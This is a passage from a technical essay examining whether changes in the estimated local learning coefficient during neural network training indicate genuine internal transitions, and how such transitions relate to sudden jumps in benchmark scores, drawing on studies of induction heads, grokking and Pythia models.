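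Cullen and colleagues measured the pull's effect in practice. They varied only the sampler's settings on a single trained network and found a log-linear relationship between $\gamma$ and the estimated LLC at several step sizes. They conclude that estimates are difficult to compare exactly with theoretical values, and can be compared with each other only if the settings stay the same.

### Signs of a failed estimate

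Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They suggest checking it with the acceptance rate from a related sampler that rejects numerically inaccurate steps, and aiming for an average of 90–95%. They advise a larger step if the rate is too low, but this must be a slip, because larger steps lower the rate further. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter were accurate over a wider range of settings.

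The appendices of both Lau and colleagues and Hoogland and colleagues recommend plotting the loss or the running estimate as the sampler moves. Several problems are visible in such plots:

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is still creeping upwards at the end | The sampler has not settled, so the estimate is too low | Take more steps and discard the early ones |
| The estimate explodes | The steps are too large | Reduce the step size |
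| The estimate is negative or keeps falling | The sampler has escaped to better parameters | Strengthen the pull, or use smaller steps or a shorter run |
| Different networks give nearly the same estimate | The pull overwhelms the loss gradient | Weaken the pull |

Some of these remedies work against each other. A stronger pull prevents escapes but makes the sampler less sensitive to the landscape, and a shorter run may end before the sampler has settled. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10. Hoogland and colleagues also advise making it as small as possible without letting the sampler escape, but their language models needed values of 100 or more. These values gave stable estimates throughout training but made the sampler somewhat less sensitive.

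A single set of sampler settings also has to work for a whole training run. Hoogland and colleagues tuned theirs on final checkpoints of the regression model and then tested them on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can fail near the beginning. If the sampler settles fully at late checkpoints but not at early ones, the estimate will rise during training even if the LLC doesn't. Changing the settings partway through would create a different artifact, a step in the estimate at that point.

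Removing failed runs can also distort a curve. In the ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand. They say that these were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. This is reasonable for a comparison of learning rates, but it would be riskier in a search for transitions, because the sampler may fail most often where the landscape is changing fastest.

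Hoogland and colleagues made their curves smoother by giving the sampler the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint. With fresh noise each time, the curve was rougher but had the same overall shape. Reusing the noise is a sensible way to compare checkpoints, but neighbouring estimates then share some of their error, so the smoothness of the published curves doesn't measure their precision.

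*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* proposes measuring the variance of the sampled losses instead of their average. This avoids choosing a reference loss, which is ambiguous when the checkpoint isn't a minimum. However, random batches also add variance. The proposed correction is to evaluate each sampled network on several fresh batches, estimate the noise from the differences between the batch losses, and subtract it.

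The correction changed the shape of the curve in a test on five small networks that classify handwritten digits. At epoch 40, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. The corrected measure fell until the middle of training and then rose, while the uncorrected one was lower at epoch 100 than at epoch 40 in every run. The correction would therefore change where someone dividing these runs into stages placed the boundaries. Lau and colleagues' estimator is less affected, because noise in the loss evaluations tends to cancel in an average but adds to a variance.

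Researchers could also check each method against the other. On a straight slope, the variance measure is too high and the usual estimate is too low. A steeper slope would therefore push the two curves apart, so it would not explain a fall in both.

### Where one stage ends and another begins

Dividing training into stages involves further choices. Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and calculate its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. They place a boundary wherever the slope is zero. If the curve flattens without becoming level, they place one at the flattest point if the slope there is below a chosen threshold.

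The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of $t$ or $\log t$, and the threshold. Once these are fixed, the procedure runs without further judgement. That prevents a researcher from moving a boundary to match a known circuit, but the procedure can still find boundaries that would disappear under another reasonable choice.

These choices affect some boundaries much more than others. At a peak or a trough, the slope is zero on both a linear and a logarithmic axis, and no threshold is needed. At a shoulder, where the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction, the boundary depends on the axis and the threshold. For example, suppose the estimated LLC rises by 10 points between steps 500 and 1,000, by 3 points between 1,000 and 2,000, and by 5 points between 2,000 and 4,000. Each interval doubles the step count, so all three have the same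 width on a logarithmic axis, and the curve has a plateau in the middle. On a linear axis, the rises are 20, 3 and 2.5 points per thousand steps, so the curve keeps getting flatter and has no separate plateau in the middle.

Four of the eight boundaries in the two transformers are turning points, and the other four are shoulders:

| | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Turning points | Steps 6,500 and 8,500 | Steps 40,000 and 320,000 |
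| Shoulders | Steps 900 and 17,000 | Steps 1,000 and 126,000 |

The two turning points in the language model enclose LM3, the stage in which previous-token heads form. They don't depend on the choice of axis or threshold, but they do depend on smoothing and checkpoint spacing, because the dip between them is shallow and lasts only 2,000 steps. Heavy smoothing would flatten it, and checkpoints 5,000 steps apart could miss it. Too little smoothing turns noise into stages, which may be why LM5 split further in some runs. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from those splits because the estimates are noisy late in training.

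A stage boundary also doesn't show that anything changed quickly. The procedure would find stages in a curve with two long, gentle rises separated by a flat stretch, just as it would in a curve with abrupt steps. To call a stage an internal transition, one has to compare its rate of change with the rates before and after it.

### Repeated runs and other measures

The main stages recurred with all five random seeds, so random fluctuations in the estimates are unlikely to explain them. But a systematic artifact would also recur with every seed. For example, if the loss surface steepens at about the same step in each run, the estimate will dip at that step every time.

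Comparing the LLC with another geometric measure can reveal some systematic errors. In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues measured curvature by tracking the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. Curvature and the estimated LLC rose together in the first part of LR2, but from about step 20,000 curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Both fell early in LR3, until curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000 while the LLC kept falling. The LLC estimates therefore don't just track the largest curvatures, even though the sampler depends on curvature.

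The comparison gives the boundaries only limited support, because the Hessian doesn't show most of them. Hoogland and colleagues say this is because a few very steep directions dominate the Hessian statistics. The turn in curvature near step 120,000 is more helpful, since it is close to the boundary at step 126,000, one of the shoulders that would otherwise depend on the choice of threshold.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure the volume around a checkpoint without Langevin sampling. They choose random directions in parameter space and find how far along each one the network's predictions change by a set amount, usually 0.01 nats of *KL divergence*, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then combine these distances into a volume, weighted by the distribution used to initialize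 the network's parameters.

This method avoids two of the LLC estimator's problems. It works even where the loss slopes at the checkpoint, because the divergence is zero there and can't be negative, and it doesn't need a pull towards the checkpoint. However, the result is a volume at one tolerance rather than an exponent, so unlike the LLC, it depends on the choice of coordinates.

When they applied the method to checkpoints of Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the volume dropped rapidly early in training and then shrank smoothly and roughly exponentially. They report no series of plateaus like the one in Hoogland and colleagues' LLC curves. This is only weak evidence against developmental stages, because the volume is so small that their effect on it would be hard to see. The final volume is about one part in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ of the initial distribution. At a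 tolerance of 0.01, a rise of 1,000 in the LLC would shrink the volume by 2,000 orders of magnitude through the exponent, which is too little to notice on a scale of 360 million.

The volume estimates have artifacts of their own. A few directions extend much further than the rest and contribute most of the volume, but random sampling almost always misses them. The simplest version of the method therefore gives volumes that are millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close the improved estimates are to the true volume. They also found that the estimated volume for an image classifier fell sharply when they lowered the tolerance to a millionth of a nat, and they traced the whole drop to the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic.

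Their results also conflict with LLC studies about degeneracy. As they varied the tolerance, the volume of Pythia 31M changed approximately as $\epsilon^{d/2}$, where $d is the number of parameters, as it would for a network with no degeneracy. They suspect this is because they used KL divergence instead of the loss, or because the initial distribution limits how far flat directions can extend. Either would mean that the two methods measure different things, so this volume curve can't be used to confirm or refute the stages in an LLC curve.

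The existing controls therefore make chance an unlikely explanation for the main stages, and no benchmark's scoring rule can have produced them. But the controls don't rule out that a gradual change crossed the sampler's resolution, or that a steeper slope lowered the estimate. Repeating the whole curve with different settings could test for both. The experiments on handwritten digits did this for five training runs and four strengths of the pull, and the early fall and late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations. A similar check on the transformers, with temperature varied as well, would show which of the eight boundaries stay in place.

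## From a change in degeneracy to a genuine internal transition

If a boundary in Hoogland and colleagues' LLC curves stayed in place under all sampler settings, it would be reasonable to conclude that something about the network changed at that point. Whether that change was a *genuine* transition depends on what "genuine" means. Researchers use the word in at least four senses, and the LLC is much better evidence for a transition in some of these senses than in others.

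### Four senses of "genuine transition"

The strictest sense comes from physics, where a phase transition is a *discontinuity in a limit*. As the system grows without bound, some quantity, or its rate of change, approaches a jump. The Bayesian transition between two regions can meet this standard because the posterior share approaches a step as the difference in LLC grows. A single training run follows one finite network through a finite number of steps, so it can't meet the standard. Researchers would have to train larger and larger networks and show that the change gets sharper.

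*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) does claim a transition in this sense, although it doesn't use the LLC. It tracks a graph of connections between a network's neurons and reports that a large connected component appears early in training, much as one does in a random graph after enough edges have been added. Several of the graph's statistics change continuously, but their derivatives jump, which would make this a second-order transition. However, the transition gradually fades as models get larger. If model size plays the role of system size, a transition should become sharper, so the result is better evidence of a fast change than of a transition.

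In this debate, "internal transition" usually means a *fast change*, one that is fast relative to the periods before and after it. The change doesn't have to be discontinuous, and an LLC curve can show it if the checkpoints are close enough together.

A *change of mechanism* is a change, fast or slow, in how the network computes its answers. It can happen without the network gaining a new ability. Barez and colleagues describe research in which the components that carry out an algorithm change during training while the algorithm stays the same, and other research in which induction heads turn into a different type of head. An LLC curve may be evidence of a change of mechanism, but confirming it requires working out what the network computes before and after.

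*Large Language Models and Emergence* requires a *new description* of the network before an ability counts as emergent. A small set of internal variables must explain and predict the behaviour, so that the individual weights no longer matter. Similarly, one could in principle predict how a fluid flows by following every molecule, but bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass are enough. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell don't require the change to be abrupt. They also point out that a program may work only once its last piece is in place, and deny that the resulting jump in performance counts as emergence.

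One of their possible examples is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello that formed an internal representation of the board. They are cautious even about this case. Another study concluded that the model's internals amount to a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the representation causes the model's predictions is weak.

We can't tell from the direction of an LLC change whether a new description has become available. A falling LLC means that fewer bits are enough to specify the parameters, but Lau and colleagues' lookup table has a low LLC and no short description. The induction circuit does have a very short description (find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it), and induction heads formed in a stage when the LLC rose.

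Havlík uses "emergent" more broadly in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. He argues that an ability such as recognising cats is emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and not to any one neuron or layer, and that the debate about metrics misses this. By that standard, nearly everything a network learns, quickly or slowly, is emergent, so measuring the speed of learning can't show whether an ability is emergent.

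### From the estimate to the geometry

The argument from the LLC to a genuine transition has four steps:

1. The estimated LLC changed.
2. Therefore the geometry of the loss around the network's parameters changed.
3. Therefore the network's internal structure changed.
4. Therefore the network went through a transition and did not just grow gradually.

The step from 1 to 2 can fail because of the sampler's resolution or the slope of the loss at the checkpoint. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a further problem when they studied the language model Pythia-1B. With the usual pull towards the checkpoint, the sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions. The estimate therefore described a region full of networks that behave differently from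 the checkpoint. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the pull.

Ji and colleagues therefore perturb one component at a time and stay inside a region where the predictions hold. They also replace the loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which avoids a nonzero slope at the checkpoint, as it did in Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates. But the measurement then reflects how tightly the parameters are tied to the network's current predictions, whether or not those predictions are good.

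### From the geometry to the structure

If "internal structure" means the way the parameters determine the outputs, step 3 is almost true by definition, because for fixed data the exact LLC can change only if the parameters move to a point where the loss surface has a different shape. Step 3 is much less certain if "structure" means the mechanism by which the network solves a task.

The toy network with the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ shows how a change in degeneracy differs from a genuine internal transition. Its weights can move along the axes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ without changing any output, although its LLC rises from $1/4$ to $1/2$.

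The collapse of the normalization weights in the regression model is a similar, real case. The estimated LLC fell sharply while the model's prediction came to depend on only a few dimensions of its internal activity, but Hoogland and colleagues found no new ability. The model may have changed its structure but not its mechanism, keeping its method for solving regression problems and shedding the parts it no longer used.

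Conversely, networks with different structures can have the same LLC. For example, two quartic directions add as much to the LLC as one quadratic direction. In a large network, one circuit could decay while another forms, and their effects on the LLC could cancel.

A qualitative change can even leave the same LLC before and after it. Take the loss $w^4 + a\,w^2$ and let $a$ fall slowly from 1 to $-1$:

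| Value of $a$ | Minima | LLC at each minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | One, at $w = 0$ | 1/2 |
| Zero | One, at $w = 0$ | 1/4 |
| Negative | Two, at $w = \pm\sqrt{-a/2}$ | 1/2 |

When $a$ becomes negative, the single solution splits in two and the network must settle on one. This split is called a *bifurcation*. The LLC dips only at the moment of the split, so checkpoints on either side would show no difference in it. Hoogland and colleagues mention bifurcation theory as one motivation for their work, but say that it focuses on degeneracy at the boundaries between stages, while they emphasise how degeneracy changes over a whole stage.

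Ji and colleagues tested how closely geometry and mechanism agree in Pythia-1B when it predicts the closing bracket in nested strings such as "( [ ] )". They first identified a circuit for this task by intervening on the network, without using geometry. Then they measured the geometry of all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feedforward blocks) at 154 checkpoints, and compared it with how much removing each component's output changed the model's predictions.

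Their main geometric measure was the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which sums the curvature of the divergence over a component's parameters. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in this trace tracked changes in the component's causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model. A different measure, which counts the directions that the data constrain and is closer to the LLC, was more specific to individual components. It tracked causal effects across components, but not the growth of a component already in the circuit.

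This moderately supports step 3 at a realistic scale. Geometry contains information about how much a component matters, although Ji and colleagues say that geometry alone can't identify which computation has changed. The study has little bearing on step 4, because Pythia-1B learned the task gradually and only partly, with a final accuracy of 59.5% on four types of bracket.

Researchers could also look for a change of mechanism without a sampler, by checking whether the loss rises along a straight line between two checkpoints in parameter space. According to Barez and colleagues, Lubana and co-authors conjecture that two minima with such a barrier between them must use different mechanisms, after accounting for networks that differ only in the order of their units. The absence of a barrier doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same. Applying this test to the checkpoints at the start and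 end of a stage would at least add evidence that doesn't share the LLC's weaknesses.

### From a change of structure to a transition

Even if a new mechanism has formed, it may have formed gradually. Induction heads are the best-studied case. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer without feedforward blocks to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled images and an unlabelled third image from the same class as one of them. The labels were random in every prompt, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. For a long time it guessed between the two labels in the prompt and was right half the time. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to almost 100%.

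To find out why this was so sudden, Singh and colleagues *clamped* parts of the circuit. They fixed the activity of a part at its ideal value from the start of training, so that the rest of the network learned as if that part were already finished:

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
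| First layer | Matching and copying in the second layer | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching in the second layer | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

They conclude that the change is sudden because three interacting subcircuits have to develop together: the first layer's previous-token heads, the matching step and the copying step.

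Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which three vectors have to multiply to the right result. A version with three single numbers is enough to show how it works. Let the loss be

$$L(a,b,c) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2,$$

start all three numbers at 0.1, and let each follow its gradient. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $bc$, so none of the numbers can learn much while the other two are small. The product takes about 8 units of time to reach 10% of its target and then only 2.0 more to reach 90%. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, the product is at 10% from the start and takes 2.2 units to reach 90%. The steep part is therefore hardly faster than ordinary smooth learning. What makes it look like a transition is the plateau before it.

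Barez and colleagues summarise the study differently. They say that many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually and that their combined effect produces the sharp change. This doesn't quite match the results. The induction heads grew stronger as the loss dropped, and the loss still dropped abruptly when Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head. The heads are additive in a different sense, because the strongest head alone gets about 98% right, and so do the other heads together.

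The distinction matters for step 4 because adding the effects of several gradually growing heads would give a gradual total, whereas multiplying them can produce a plateau and a sudden rise.

This circuit forms quickly, and its formation changes the mechanism from guessing between two labels to finding the right one. The change isn't a discontinuity in a limit. Krakauer and his co-authors would not find its abruptness impressive, because a circuit that needs all three subcircuits is an instance of the program they describe, which works only when complete.

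We can't distinguish the two kinds of learning from an LLC change alone. In the run with $b$ and $c$ clamped, the loss is the same parabola $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$ throughout, and $a$ approaches its target without a plateau. With the sampler settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, the estimate would still rise from about $-2.8$ at $a = 0.1$ to about $0.1$ at $a = 1$, because the slope of the loss at the start lowers the estimate there.

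A fast change should at least stand out from the stages around it. Over the language model's last four stages, the LLC changed at these average rates:

| Stage | LLC change per 1,000 steps | LLC change per doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|
| LM2 | +4.0 | +7.9 |
| LM3 | −0.8 | −4.1 |
| LM4 (induction heads form) | +1.0 | +8.6 |
| LM5 | +0.05 | +1.1 |

The LLC changed much faster in LM4 than in LM5. But compared with LM3, it changed in the opposite direction, only slightly faster per training step and about twice as fast per doubling of training steps. These averages could hide a short burst of change within LM4, but they support a turning point in the network's development better than a sudden event.

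Transitions may be even less visible in larger models. Hoogland and colleagues expect qualitative changes in these models to be more gradual, with brief pauses in between. This may be because a large model forms many circuits at overlapping times, so even abrupt changes add up to a smooth curve. A single change is also harder to see in a larger model, since a circuit that adds 9 points to the LLC is obvious when the total is around 50 but too small to notice when it is 50,000.

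The loss can also stay flat and then drop suddenly when at least part of the internal change is gradual. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied mostly shallow transformers that learn algorithmic tasks abruptly after a long plateau. During the plateau, the networks often found a partial solution, produced repetitive outputs, and represented different tokens almost identically, while their attention patterns slowly moved towards the right configuration. Gopalani and Hu also found the repetition and similar representations early in the training of large language models, including Pythia. Grokking can follow the same pattern. In networks that learn modular addition, the general method develops during the plateau, well before accuracy on new examples jumps.

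### Could the loss explain both?

The LLC and the quality of the network's answers could change together because falling loss causes both. As training lowers the loss, the network uses more of its parameters, which raises the LLC. Its answers also improve, because a lower loss means better predictions. The LLC would then add no information beyond the loss curve.

Part of the data fits this explanation well. In both LR1 and LR2, the regression model's LLC rose by about 67 points for every unit the loss fell. That relationship did not hold over LR3 and LR4, when the loss fell by only 0.12 and the LLC fell by 56 instead of rising. In the language model, the loss fell by nearly the same amount in LM4 and LM5, but the LLC rose by 8.6 in LM4, when induction heads formed, and by only 1.8 in LM5, where nobody found a new structure.

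A single run can't fully answer the objection. If the loss falls steadily, anything else that changes during training can be written as some function of it. Comparing networks with the same loss is more informative. The ResNet18 models, for example, had different estimated LLCs although most had a training loss near zero, so the LLC isn't just the loss in another form. But the common cause could also be something broader, such as an increase in how sensitive the whole network is to its weights. The shared trend in Pythia-1B suggests that this is a serious possibility.

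The most interesting common cause would be the internal structure itself. If a new circuit changes both the loss surface and the network's answers, the change in the LLC results from the circuit and has no influence of its own. The LLC would still be useful evidence that the circuit had formed, and only the stronger claim that degeneracy causes development would be ruled out.

The study's first title, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), did not include that claim. Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues called a workshop version *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*. A later preprint added the verb "drives" to the title. Hoogland and colleagues dropped it from the journal version, so the title now matches the evidence, which consists of changes that coincide. They did not rule out a causal link.

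A causal test is hard to design because the LLC is a property of the parameters and the data, so nobody can change it without changing one of them. A more practical experiment would target a structure that is supposed to explain an LLC change, for example by preventing the regression model's normalization weights from collapsing. If the LLC then stayed high and the model still became worse on large inputs, the fall in the LLC could not be the cause of that weakness.

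### How much should an LLC change persuade us?

The four steps are all uncertain, so it is better to treat an LLC change as evidence that raises a probability than as proof. Suppose a stage of training was either a *reorganization*, in which one mechanism quickly replaced another, or gradual learning. Before looking at the LLC, a researcher gives reorganization a probability of 30%. Assume also that the estimated LLC changes noticeably in 80% of reorganizations and in 40% of periods of gradual learning. If the researcher observes a change, the probability of a reorganization becomes

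$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.24}{0.52} \approx 46\%.$$

The change in the LLC raises the probability of a reorganization, but gradual learning is still more likely. If the LLC stays flat, the probability of a reorganization falls to 12.5%. These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often either kind of learning changes the LLC.

The result depends mostly on the rate of false alarms. Even if every reorganization changed the LLC, the probability would rise only to 52%. Reducing the share of gradual periods that show an LLC change has a much larger effect:

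| Gradual periods with an LLC change | Probability of reorganization after a change |
|---|---|
| 40% | 46% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 5% | 87% |

Researchers could measure this rate directly. Clamped networks like those of Singh and colleagues would be good controls, because some are known to learn smoothly. If the procedure for finding stages also reported boundaries in the smooth runs, the boundaries it reports elsewhere would be weaker evidence of genuine transitions.

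A more specific observation would also produce fewer false alarms. Almost any learning might change the LLC of a whole network, but a change confined to two attention heads and to repeated text is much harder to explain without the induction circuit, especially if it appears between checkpoints with nearly the same loss. Predicting the step and the component in advance would also reduce false alarms, because researchers couldn't choose the match afterwards. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers have so far matched LLC changes to known events only after training, and have not yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

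Repeating the run with more random seeds may add little evidence, because if gradual learning changes the LLC in one run of a given network, it will probably do so in the others too. Five runs that all showed the change would raise the probability from 30% to 93% only if each counted as independent evidence.

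## Matching internal transitions to benchmark jumps

An internal transition matters to the dispute about emergent abilities only if someone can connect it to a benchmark jump. Either can happen without the other. Even when both happen, the metric can change how large the jump looks and when it seems to occur.

### Four combinations

A network may or may not go through an internal transition, and its score on a task may or may not jump. Researchers have found plausible examples of all four combinations:

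| | Benchmark jump | No benchmark jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal transition** | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves sharply | The heads of a list-sorting network divide the numbers between them, but the network gets no better at lists with closer numbers |
| **No internal transition** | A method for modular addition develops gradually, then accuracy on new sums jumps | A small language model's loss keeps falling, but nobody finds a new structure or behaviour |

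Induction heads are the clearest case of an internal transition with a matching jump. Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning as the difference between two losses. This metric is continuous, so it didn't create the jump. The jump therefore contradicts the strong reading of the metric-artifact critique, which is a general claim about neural networks. It doesn't affect the weak reading, which concerns the published curves of particular abilities.

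The list-sorting network that Urdshals and Urdshals studied shows that a flat score is poor evidence of a stable network. Some internal transitions may seem to have no matching benchmark jump only because researchers tested the network too early. For example, Barez and colleagues describe work by Zucchet and co-authors in which circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was on a plateau, and performance improved rapidly afterwards. If training had stopped during the plateau, the model would have had an internal transition and no jump.

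A discontinuous metric can't fully explain grokking, because the loss on new sums, which is a continuous metric, also drops sharply. Grokking still looks like the best case for the critique, since the jump comes without an equally sudden internal change. Nanda and co-authors worked out how a trained network did modular addition, then defined a *progress measure*, a number calculated from the network's internals that changes continuously as the mechanism forms. It rose gradually during the plateau, long before accuracy on new sums jumped. A jump can come from the output responding nonlinearly to gradual changes in the network's components, as well as from a score responding nonlinearly to gradual changes in the output.

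The metric-artifact critique explains a jump only if the jump disappears under a continuous metric, as most of GPT-3's jump in arithmetic did. Even then, the network may have had an internal transition that doesn't show in its outputs.

Whether grokking involves an internal transition also depends on the internal measure. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimated LLC peaked and began to fall as accuracy on new sums rose. The progress measure and the LLC may differ because the progress measure tracks the general method, while the LLC also reflects the removal of the memorised solution. Anyone who reports that a network had "no internal transition" should therefore name the measure they used.

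For the remaining combination, the best example is LM5, the last stage of Hoogland and colleagues' language model.

Du and colleagues provide many more examples of smooth scores, although they didn't examine the internals of their models. The eight tasks on which scores improved steadily used exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, the same kinds of metric as the four tasks with a threshold. The reading test RACE and MMLU both use multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, but only MMLU had a threshold. Du and colleagues suspect the difference is due to difficulty.

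So a discontinuous metric isn't enough to produce a jump. This is consistent with the critique, because an average over questions of varied difficulty can rise smoothly even if the model's answer to each question changes suddenly. But we can't use the metric alone to predict which tasks will show a jump.

### How a metric exaggerates a real change

A jump can have an internal cause and still owe much of its size to the metric. Suppose a new circuit quickly raises the probability of each correct token from 0.6 to 0.9, and the rest of training slowly raises it to 0.99. If errors on different tokens are independent, the scores are:

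| Score | Before the circuit | After the circuit | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token probability | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Exact match, 5-token answers | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Exact match, 20-token answers | 0.00004 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

The circuit raises the probability of each correct token from 0.6 to 0.9, a factor of 1.5, but makes a correct five-token answer 7.6 times as probable. A researcher who saw only the exact-match score would overestimate the change in the network, while one who saw the smaller per-token increase might dismiss the jump as an artifact and miss the circuit.

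With 20-token answers, the circuit raises the score only from zero to 12%. Most of the increase comes later, while the network improves slowly and nothing new is forming. So the same metric exaggerates the circuit's effect on short answers and hides most of it on long ones.

Measuring how much of the improvement in a continuous score happens during the internal transition is more useful than asking whether the jump is "real". In this example, the average log-probability of a correct token rises by 0.50 nats in total, including 0.41 while the circuit forms. The circuit therefore accounts for about four fifths of the improvement, regardless of answer length.

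### How a metric moves the date of a jump

Exact match also makes an improvement appear later. Suppose the per-token probability follows a logistic curve in training time,

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant and $p$ passes one half at $t = 0$. The score for an $L$-token answer is $p^L$, which passes one half when $p = 2^{-1/L}$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t_L = \tau \ln\frac{1}{2^{1/L} - 1}.$$

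For long answers this is close to $\tau\ln(L/\ln 2)$, so each doubling of the length adds about $0.7\tau$ to the delay:

| Answer length | $p$ when the score passes one half | Delay | Time for the score to rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.50 | 0 | $4.4\tau$ |
| 5 tokens | 0.87 | $1.9\tau$ | $3.3\tau$ |
| 20 tokens | 0.97 | $3.3\tau$ | $3.1\tau$ |
| 100 tokens | 0.99 | $5.0\tau$ | $3.1\tau$ |

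The delay keeps growing with the length of the answer, but the rise gets only about 30% shorter. If the per-token probability really follows a logistic curve from near zero to near one, exact match can postpone a slow improvement but can't turn it into a sudden one. (It can do more if the probability follows some other curve, such as the slow approach to 1 that a power law implies.)

A delay of this size could put a jump in the wrong developmental stage. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, induction heads formed in stage LM4, between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Suppose the model's probability of correctly predicting each token in a repeated passage rose from 10% to 90% over that period. It would reach 50% at step 12,750, and $\tau$ would be about 1,900 steps. Exact match would reach 50% near step 16,400 on 5-token continuations and near step 19,200 on 20-token continuations. Step 19,200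 is in LM5, the stage in which nobody found a new structure. A researcher who used only the 20-token test might conclude that the improvement was unrelated to induction heads.

A more lenient metric can make the jump come too early. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts at a single token succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^5$, which passes one half $1.9\tau$ before $p$ does. So a gap between an internal transition and a jump doesn't prove that they are separate events, whichever comes first.

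Rescoring the same outputs with a continuous metric can often show whether the original metric caused the gap. If the gap remains, the ability may depend on something besides the new structure, such as a second circuit that forms later.

### Matches that happen by chance

Even unrelated events in a training run can fall close together. Suppose a researcher counts a jump as matched if it lies within a window around any of four stage boundaries. If each window covers 10% of the training axis and the windows don't overlap, a jump at a random position has a 40% chance of matching. If the researcher tests three unrelated abilities, the chance of at least one match is $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78%.

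The four boundaries in Hoogland and colleagues' language model are at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, in a run of 50,000 steps. Windows of 5,000 steps centered on these boundaries cover only 31% of the run, because two of them overlap and one extends past the start of training. But jumps are probably more common early in training, because networks learn so much then. If all jumps occurred at random within the first 20,000 steps, the same windows would contain 77% of them. Windows of 1,000 steps would contain 20%.

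Repeating the run with new random seeds doesn't solve this problem if the timing barely varies, because two unrelated changes that always happen near steps 8,000 and 9,000 will appear to match every time. Repeated runs are more informative when the timing varies. For example, five seeds would go through the internal transition and the benchmark jump in the same order by chance only once in 120 cases.

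Apart from chance, the timings could match because one seed learns everything faster than another, which would make all of its transitions early. To rule that out, researchers have to change when the structure forms and see whether the ability also appears earlier or later.

### Moving the induction circuit

Olsson and colleagues did this with a change to the architecture that they call a *smeared key*. In a transformer, each position in the text has a *key*, a list of numbers that attention heads use to decide whether the position is relevant. Normally a key describes the current token, so a head needs help from an earlier layer to find positions by the token that came before them. The smeared key mixes in the previous position's key:

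$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the key at "sat" now also contains information about "cat". A single head can therefore match the second "cat" to the key at "sat" and copy "sat".

With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual, as one would expect if induction heads produce most in-context learning. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might have come early and the rest at the usual time.

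The one-layer result also weakens the rival explanation that in-context learning improves because the network learns to chain operations across layers. A one-layer model can't do this, yet it still acquired the ability to learn in context. Other mechanisms may contribute in deeper models. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large improvement in in-context learning, and they consider this experiment weak evidence about large models.

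### Suppressing attention to grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened on a different structure in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. (The Chen who led the toy-model study is a different person.) Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, when the model predicts "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation *syntactic attention structure*. They measured it by counting how often each word's strongest attention link was to its grammatical partner.

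They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The model has to give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, for example "These patients do respect themselves" over "These patients do respect himself", so guessing scores 50%.

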